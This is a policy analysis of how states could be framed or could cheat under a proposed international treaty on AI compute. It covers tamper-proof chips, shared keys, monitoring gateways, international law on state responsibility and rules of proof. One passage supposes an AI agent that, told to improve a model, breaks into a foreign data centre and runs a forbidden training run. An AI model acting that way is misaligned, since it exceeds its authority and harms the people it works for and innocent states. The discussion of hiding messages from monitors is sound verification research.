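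Real parties would not be independent. If the three signers are the accused state, its accuser and a neutral party, then requiring all three signatures lets a guilty state block every charge by withholding its own. Requiring only two lets the neutral party decide, so the accuser could forge a charge, or the accused could block one, by bribing, threatening or hacking the neutral party. With three neutral parties and three of five signatures required, each side would have to compromise two of them.

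The third outcome can be combined with a high threshold. A treaty with three parties could require all three to agree on "violation" or all three to agree on "compliant", and treat anything else as undetermined. Forging either answer would then take all three, but any one party could still make the result undetermined. Under the assumptions in the table, there is a 27.1 per cent chance that at least one party is in a position to do this. That is a serious drawback if every undetermined case needs an inspection, but a much smaller one if power records can settle most of them.

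### Sharing control of keys, updates and revocation

The same arithmetic applies to the other powers over the chips, but the best number of signatures differs for each. Accusing a state should require many signatures, while keeping an innocent state's chips running should require only a few.

Aarne and Petrie apply this idea to operating licences, the signed permissions a chip needs to keep working. If a licence from any one of several major states is enough, a chip would stop only if all of them refused. For firmware, they suggest requiring every approving state to sign a new version but letting a smaller number, perhaps a majority or even a single state, extend the life of the old one. One state could then no longer idle its rival's data centres by refusing to sign an update before the three-month deadline. But a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old version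 for its own chips, so extensions would have to be public or need more than one signature.

Revoking a chip's certificate could similarly require two of three parties to agree, so that neither a manufacturer nor an official acting alone could make a country's untampered chips fail their checks. But if someone really had stolen a key, the thief could keep using it until two parties agreed. As a compromise, any party could suspend a certificate for a few days, during which reports from that chip would count as undetermined, while permanent revocation would still require two parties. Each party would need a limit on how often it could suspend certificates, or it could keep a rival's chips suspended indefinitely.

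The parties could copy Simmons's chain for the root key. Each would issue its own certificate for every genuine chip, and the monitoring body would accept only chips that had all of them. Nobody could then fabricate evidence of a secret data centre full of chips without every party's root key. Production would be slower and easier to obstruct, since a party could refuse to certify a rival's new chips, but at least the refusal would be public and come before any accusation.

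### Records that the host can check

A host can answer a charge much better if it has an identical copy of everything the monitor received. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway would hash the traffic passing in and out and send only the hashes to the monitor. The host would keep the traffic in case the monitor later asked about a particular hash.

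The gateway contains devices that one side or the other does not trust, so the design relies on optical splitters, which divide the light in one fibre between two others. Splitters contain no electronics that could hide a function, and both sides can inspect them. One splitter gives the host a copy of every hash sent to the monitor. The host recomputes each hash from its own copy of the traffic, so if the monitor's device sends a false one, the host can detect the mismatch and object immediately.

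The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic in which someone might hide a message. Whoever chose those numbers could use them to hide a message too, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's device first commits to a number without revealing it. Then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ:

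0110 combined with 1011 = 1101

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. A treaty could use the same method to pick which chips to inspect, so that neither an accused state nor its accuser could steer the choice.

Copied records protect the host against invented messages but not against real traffic that it cannot explain. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related system, in which the host has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted a randomly chosen output. An intruder could frame the host without a key or a forbidden model by sending meaningless data out of the building, since no permitted computation could account for that output. Encrypted model weights also look like noise, so the monitoring body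 could not rule out cheating just because the data seemed meaningless.

One of the gateway's possible defences would make failures harder to interpret as evidence. A host could use fake breakdowns to signal to the outside, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the gateway could insert false failures that look exactly like real ones. Investigators would have to remove these before judging whether a cluster of failures was natural, so the parties would need a sealed list of the false ones.

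### Chips, factories and cameras

Other measures protect the hardware or record who has been near it.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved sample chips | Hiding a flaw that every chip of one type shares | Chips that nobody uses; it can miss a few altered chips and anything done after delivery |
| Joint production oversight | Altering chips at the factory, or lying about how many it made | Rivals' staff inside a sensitive factory; no protection after delivery |
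| Power-on logs | Switching a chip off unnoticed in order to tamper with it | The host must explain every outage, and a framer can cause one |
| Cameras | Reaching the chips unseen | The images must not reveal what the chips compute; an insider's normal visit looks innocent |

In the dispute over Iran's centrifuge parts, inspectors had to wait for Pakistan to provide parts for comparison. If several parties each kept a few sealed chips from every production batch, an accused state would not have to depend on another owner for samples. Aarne and Petrie also want security researchers to receive randomly selected devices to attack, which might reveal a weakness before anyone used it to frame a state.

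A comparison can still miss a well-hidden alteration. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a circuit by changing only the distribution of the chemical impurities that make silicon conduct. They added no parts and left the layout unchanged, so the alteration was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. If the chips looked identical, investigators would have learned something about how the disputed chip behaved, but they could not rule out tampering.

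For production, Aarne and Petrie recommend that someone other than the manufacturer test each guarantee processor, and that the overseers pay outside teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the whole process. These attempts would show how a framer might succeed. But an agency that found a way to defeat the process might prefer to keep it secret, so a reward would work better with independent researchers.

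Aarne and Petrie also want owners to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. That stops a cheat from reporting working chips as broken and using them elsewhere. But destroying them would also remove the best evidence in a framing case, so the facility should keep any device that raised an alarm until the parties close the case.

Power-on logs and camera footage are most useful when they are sent off-site immediately. A chip that wipes itself may also erase its own log, and at Karaj the recordings disappeared along with a camera's memory unit. Sending encrypted copies to two parties at once would prevent a repeat of the Karaj dispute. The host would also need to keep a copy, because footage of an unfamiliar technician might be the only sign that anyone had touched the chips.

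### Machine-checked proofs of firmware

In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input it could receive, and a second, much simpler program checks each step of the proof. Testing can only show that a program behaved correctly on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification suits a treaty between rivals because a state can check a proof from its rival's laboratory on its own computers, without having to trust whoever wrote it.

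Such a proof might show, for instance, that no message up to a certain size can make a guarantee processor's firmware crash with a memory error. These proofs have traditionally taken a great deal of expert work. The best-known example, for a small operating system kernel called seL4, took 20 person-years. Proofs are more manageable if the most sensitive part of a device is very small. Cankaya cites a prototype that checks a processor's work before releasing the results. Its logic takes only 3,543 lines of code, few enough for a proof to be practical.

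Memory errors matter because an intruder can often use them to take control of a device by sending it a malformed message. Proofs like these could therefore close one of the cheaper routes to a false verdict. They don't show that the verdict is right. For that, the parties would need to prove something closer to the treaty's own terms, such as this:

the firmware signs "violation" only if the recorded total exceeds the limit

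Even if that statement is true, the recorded total may be false. The statement also depends on the chip running the program correctly, which a sudden drop in voltage can prevent, and on nobody else having the signing key. Someone could also write the rule down incorrectly, and the checker would then confirm that the firmware followed the wrong rule.

Aarne and Petrie also note that enclosures and other physical defences are much harder to verify formally than firmware or a processor's logical design. Cankaya would rely on proofs only for very small tasks, such as comparing two results, and leave the heavy computing to faster hardware that nobody has to trust. To keep that hardware from faking a match, the small verified device sends it the inputs needed to repeat the computation but not the host's claimed answer.

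### What exists so far

Several of the parts are already used for other purposes. Anyone can inspect open designs for security processors, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network, which is close to what a data centre gateway would have to do.

Nuclear monitoring has produced working equipment and prototypes. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures for the worldwide network of test-ban stations, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reported a successful test in which a station replaced its own signing keys on command. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) described a "Red Box" under development for monitoring warheads, which would let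 the host review data and remove secrets before the monitor saw them, while preserving the monitor's confidence that the rest was authentic. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described cameras, door switches and motion detectors that sign and number every message and destroy their private keys if someone tampers with them. These last devices would provide good evidence in a data centre, though a framer could open a device's case to stop it from signing messages.

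Nuclear researchers had much less success with electronics that both sides could trust. Cankaya says they tried for three decades and managed it only for extremely simple chips. Scher and Thiergart think that the two sides might need years of collaboration to trust the hardware in a shared AI data centre, and that existing open-source processors are far slower than leading AI chips. These difficulties are a good reason to prefer designs in which each side needs to trust only its own device.

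The paired guarantee processors, the three comparing clusters and the gateway are all still proposals. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many verification technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack. Cankaya and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the gateway still needed practical testing. Their software simulation of part of it ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

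## Is a state answerable for what others did on its chips, and who must prove it?

Under general international law, a state's responsibility for a forbidden job run on chips in its territory depends on who ran the job, and the accuser normally has to prove the charge. A treaty can change both rules. The most detailed draft of an AI agreement makes states answerable for more than general law does, but does not settle who must prove what.

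### A true report and the wrong culprit

The hardest case is when an insider, an intruder or an AI agent runs a real forbidden job on a state's chips, and the chips report it correctly. None of the evidence is forged, so the signatures are valid, a second guarantee processor produces the same report as the first, and the power records match. The accused state can dispute only whether it was to blame.

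The training run needed to frame a state could be quite small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a proposed treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and, for existing models, further training above 10²³. By its figures, 10,000 H100s would reach the higher limit in 1.2 days. They would reach the lower one in under three hours, using about $56,000 of computing at $2 per chip-hour. An intruder with a stolen administrator's account might be able to break the lower limit in one night.

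An AI agent might violate the treaty on another country's chips without anyone ordering or wanting it to. Suppose a company tells its agent to improve a model, and the agent breaks into a data centre abroad and starts a training run there that exceeds the treaty's limit. The company might not notice. The host country's government might not find out for months, so its first denial would be sincere but wrong.

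### Whose act is it?

Lawyers usually start with the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often treat them as a statement of existing law. Under the articles, a state is responsible only if the act counts as its own and breaks one of its obligations.

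| Who ran the forbidden job | Is it the host state's act? | Article |
|---|---|---|
| An official following orders | Yes | 4 |
| An official acting in an official capacity but against orders | Yes | 7 |
| A private person or company that the state instructed, directed or controlled | Yes | 8 |
| A private person, company or intruder acting alone | No, unless the state later adopts the act as its own | 11 |

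Article 7 works against a framed state. The International Law Commission cites the case of Caire, a Frenchman whom Mexican officers shot after he refused to give them money. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as officers. By the same reasoning, if a technician in a government data centre used an official account to start a forbidden run, the run would probably count as the state's act, even if a rival had bribed the technician. A framer would therefore do better to bribe a government employee than a private contractor.

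The host could reply that the rival directed the technician, which would make the run also the rival's act under Article 8. But the host would need evidence of the bribe, and proving the rival's part might not remove the host's own responsibility.

Article 8 requires more than general support. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels did just because it had trained, armed and paid them. A government that subsidises a data centre would likewise not be responsible for every job a tenant runs there.

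Adoption under Article 11 is easier to avoid. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court found that the seizure became Iran's act only when Iran's leaders endorsed it. A state that found an unauthorised model on its chips and began using it would risk becoming responsible for it in the same way. It should seal the model and report it rather than delete it, because deletion would destroy evidence.

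The articles make no specific provision for AI agents. The simplest approach is to treat an agent as a tool of whoever runs it. Articles 4 and 7 would then cover a ministry's agent even when it ignored its instructions, while a private company's agent would not commit an act of state unless the state had directed it. If an American company's agent broke into a foreign data centre, for example, the company's nationality alone would not make that an act of the United States. A ministry might argue that its agent's behaviour was an unforeseeable accident, but this would become less convincing if such incidents became common.

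### A duty not to violate, or a duty to prevent

The treaty's wording can matter more than any of these rules. Suppose a foreign intruder runs a forbidden job in a private data centre:

- If the treaty says that no party shall conduct such a run, the host has not broken it.
- If each party must take all reasonable steps to prevent such runs, the host has broken it only if its precautions were inadequate.
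- If each party must prevent such runs, the host has broken it whatever precautions it took.

The strict version would prevent a government from escaping blame by hiding its own project inside a friendly company. But it would make framing much easier, because the framer would only need to get the job to run, and an innocent host could not clear itself even by catching the intruder.

The International Court of Justice took the middle approach to the duty to prevent genocide in a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia. A state had to use the means reasonably available to it, but it did not have to succeed. An AI treaty would need to spell out what this standard requires, since any successful intrusion suggests that a precaution failed. The parties could agree in advance on a list of precautions, such as two-person approval for large jobs and logs copied off-site, and a host that followed the list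 would have done its duty.

The text by Scher and colleagues mixes these approaches. Its first article says each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders, which sounds strict. The article on training limits says a party must not "permit" others to exceed them. A state that knew nothing about a run could argue it had permitted nothing, so the two articles could lead to opposite answers in the insider case.

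Another provision makes the insider case more dangerous. Any unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If there is credible evidence that "a State or other actor" is pursuing that aim, other parties may take "Protective Actions", which include, as a last resort, cyber sabotage and military strikes on the hardware. An intruder's run could expose an innocent country's data centre to attack without anyone deciding that the country was guilty.

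There is a case for taking protective action even against an innocent host, because a dangerous training run is dangerous whoever started it. But that justification ends when the run does, and the text requires protective actions to stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased. An innocent host can therefore protect itself best by halting the run and reporting it, as the text already requires of any party that discovers one. The text does not promise that a party that reports a run will escape punishment. Such a promise would encourage honesty, but it should probably cover only reports made before the host knew of an alarm. Otherwise, a state that was cheating could wait until it was caught and then claim to have discovered an intruder.

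### Mines in the Corfu Channel

The International Court of Justice has twice had to decide what a state is responsible for when nobody can prove who carried out an attack. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in a channel in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 newly laid mines there. Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Britain's main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines loaded onto two ships that then left port.

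In the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the judges found the evidence insufficient for "a charge of such exceptional gravity" and concluded that the minelayers were unknown. One of Albania's lawyers suggested that Greece had laid the mines. Greece had a possible motive, since it claimed territory beside the channel and considered itself technically at war with Albania, but the judges dismissed the suggestion as conjecture.

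Albania lost anyway, because the judges decided that it must have known about the mines. They held that controlling the waters did not prove this or shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state's control of its territory prevents others from collecting direct evidence there, so an accuser may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as it leaves no reasonable doubt. The accused also cannot simply answer that it knows nothing, and may have to say what it has done to find out.

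The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts sent a blacked-out boat through the area on a moonless night, and observers at a lookout post could see and hear it. Albania's later behaviour also counted against it. It protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation, whereas Greece appointed a commission immediately. The judges held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, though its lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion.

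By this standard, an alarm from a state's chips would not prove that its government knew of the run. A job that kept 10,000 chips busy for weeks would be as hard to miss as a minefield laid in front of a lookout post, but a government could easily overlook a few hours' work on one rack. Investigators could copy the boat experiment by starting a harmless job of the same size, from the same kind of account and at the same time of night, to see whether the operators noticed. The host's reaction would also matter, because an innocent government should be at least as angry about the intrusion as about the accusation.

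The judgment protects an accused state less than it first appears to. A law-journal note, *Corfu Channel Case*, argues that by accepting circumstantial evidence of Albania's knowledge, the court in practice shifted the burden of proof. It also reports that the judges unanimously condemned the British minesweeping as unlawful, although the mines it found were central to Britain's case. Similarly, an accuser that hacked into a data centre for evidence might break the law and still be able to use what it found.

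### A missile and a mine in the Gulf

The other case included something close to a framing claim. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the conflict.

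The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible for a missile attack. The American argument failed because the evidence against Iran was insufficient, so the judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was the more likely culprit. The Americans had recovered no fragments of the missile, and their satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he made his statement ten years later, and its Arabic version did not give the direction of flight. The judges treated shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran as second-hand evidence.

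In April 1988 an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine, and the United States attacked more platforms. Other mines found nearby had serial numbers that matched those on known Iranian mines. In *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since both Iran and Iraq had been laying mines. The court ruled that the American attacks were not justified, but it rejected Iran's claim for compensation for a separate reason.

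Like those serial numbers, a chip's signature identifies the equipment but not who used it. If a tribunal followed the same approach, a state accused of ordering a forbidden run could win by showing that the evidence did not establish its involvement. It would not have to prove that someone had framed it, or who had.

However, winning in court might come too late to help. The court ruled 16 years after the first attack, long after the platforms had been damaged or destroyed. A rule that the accuser must prove its case would do little to protect a state framed under an AI treaty, unless the accuser had to prove it before acting.

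### Three rules of proof

An AI treaty could adopt the rule from the Gulf case, reverse it, or divide the burden between the two sides.

| Rule | A framed innocent state | A cheat that claims it was framed |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser must prove who was responsible | Usually escapes punishment, but may remain under suspicion | Often escapes too, because the evidence is in its own buildings |
| The host must explain every alarm | May lose because it does not know what happened | Knows what happened and can prepare a false explanation |
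| The host must grant agreed access, after which the accuser must prove its case | Can meet its duty without solving the crime | Must let inspectors in or lose, but may have removed evidence first |

Requiring the accuser to prove everything is fair only if the accuser can get the evidence. Otherwise a state that cheated can refuse access and then object that nothing has been proved. The Corfu Channel judgment partly solves this by letting judges draw inferences from indirect evidence, but inferences about a few hours of computing would be weaker than those about a minefield.

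Making the host explain every alarm is worse, because it favours a well-prepared cheat over an innocent government. An innocent government may never find out what caused an alarm, just as the IAEA had no explanation of its own for some of the enriched particles at Turquzabad. A cheat knows what happened, so it can choose a story that fits the evidence.

The divided burden is the best of the three because the host can meet it even if it has no idea who ran the job. It can still hand over logs, open a building and make its staff available. The parties would have to define this access before any dispute, including the deadlines and the rooms inspectors may enter, or they would argue about whether the host had given enough. If the site also held military secrets, the host could meet its duty by admitting a neutral team with a narrow remit.

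A state that cheated and thoroughly removed the evidence could also grant access and escape blame. Early access reduces this risk but cannot remove it. If the parties find the remaining risk unacceptable, they can let the tribunal treat missing records as evidence against the host, but a framer could then delete records to make the host look guilty.

The rule also needs a standard of proof, which should depend on the proposed response. Acting against a state makes sense if

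chance of guilt > harm to an innocent state ÷ (harm to an innocent state + harm of letting a cheat go)

Suppose, with invented figures, that bombing an innocent state's data centre would be nine times as bad as letting a cheat go. The chance of guilt should then exceed 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 per cent, before an attack. If wrongly imposed sanctions would be as bad as letting a cheat go, the threshold for sanctions is 50 per cent. If a wrongly imposed short pause would be a ninth as bad, the threshold for a pause is 10 per cent. In the earlier example, where records showed a real workload and cheating was 87 per cent likely, these thresholds would permit a pause and sanctions but not an attack.

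Governments would not agree on such exact numbers. But they could agree that a credible alarm is enough to justify an inspection, that sanctions require evidence of who was responsible, and that force requires near-certainty or an immediate danger.

### What the draft agreement provides

Under the text by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects another of a violation must notify it. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. They modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. They hope a faster process will persuade states to wait for a ruling before using force. Even so, 10,000 H100s could exceed the main training limit four times in five days.

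If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accused state and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors.

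The council can order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Either could also block an inspection that might clear the other, which would help a government that had planted the evidence. This power to block matters less at declared data centres, where the text provides for continuous monitoring, possibly including resident inspectors. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it has, but the text gives an accused country outside the council no equal right to see the evidence.

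*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handles some of this better. Its 15-member council approves inspections by majority vote, so no country has a veto. If the monitoring agency decides that a declared training run broke the treaty, it must give every party enough information to judge for itself.

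Neither version addresses planted evidence. Both refer to "credible" information and evidence, but neither specifies how strong the proof must be, which side must provide it, or what happens to a state that fabricates evidence. The closest provisions protect whistleblowers only if they act in good faith, and let states complain about the misuse of protective actions.

Some of the rules would still help a framed state. Both versions forbid states from destroying even broken chips without supervision, which would preserve the hardware for examination. But another rule requires a site's chips to be switched off if the monitoring methods there can no longer provide enough assurance, so a saboteur could close a data centre by disabling its monitoring equipment, even if no one had found a violation.

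### What to do while nobody knows

The monitoring body cannot wait for certainty, because a cheat would use the time to finish a model or copy it elsewhere. It needs temporary measures that it can take without deciding who is guilty:

1. Stop the suspect job, block new ones and disconnect the affected chips from outside networks, but leave the power on.
2. Copy the logs, the contents of working memory and any unexplained model into storage that both sides seal.
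3. Bring in more inspectors, and keep the affected chips under seal and on camera.
4. Let the host move its permitted work to other monitored chips, and release the affected ones as inspectors clear them.

The order matters because the draft's shutdown rule might cause an immediate power cut, which could erase the diagnostic data in working memory. Those data might be the only record of whose account started the job. Sealing the storage also keeps a cheat from getting the finished model, even if the investigation takes months.

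At $2 per chip-hour, keeping 10,000 H100s idle would cost about $480,000 a day, or $2.4 million over the five days allowed for an answer. A large country could afford this far more easily than sanctions. A smaller country with only one large data centre might lose most of its AI services, so being able to move work elsewhere would matter more to it.

The main objection is that a framer gains even from a pause. In a close race, a rival might be satisfied with a two-week delay, and a saboteur could cause repeated alarms. A treaty could limit the damage by confining each pause to the affected chips and ending it after a few days unless the monitoring body gave reasons to extend it. A shared fund could compensate hosts that inspectors cleared, though it could not restore the lost time.

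A mirrored pause would go further by making the accuser switch off as much computing power as the accused, so a treaty partner would gain no lead by framing its rival. But an outside state with its own AI programme could then slow two competitors with one false alarm. A state that had fallen behind could also set off its own chips' alarms to stop the leader. It would be safer to require a mirrored pause only when a party asked to extend the first one, so that the accuser had to switch off its own chips to get more time.

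After repeated alarms at one site with no violation found, the monitoring body could let the chips keep running with inspectors present and separate power meters on each rack. A cheating host would have little chance to use the chips for a forbidden run, and a saboteur could no longer stop them just by causing another alarm. The host would have to accept more outsiders near its secrets, which might be what the saboteur wanted. The extra inspectors should therefore come from countries with no stake in the dispute, and the host should be able to reject individual inspectors but not the inspection itself.
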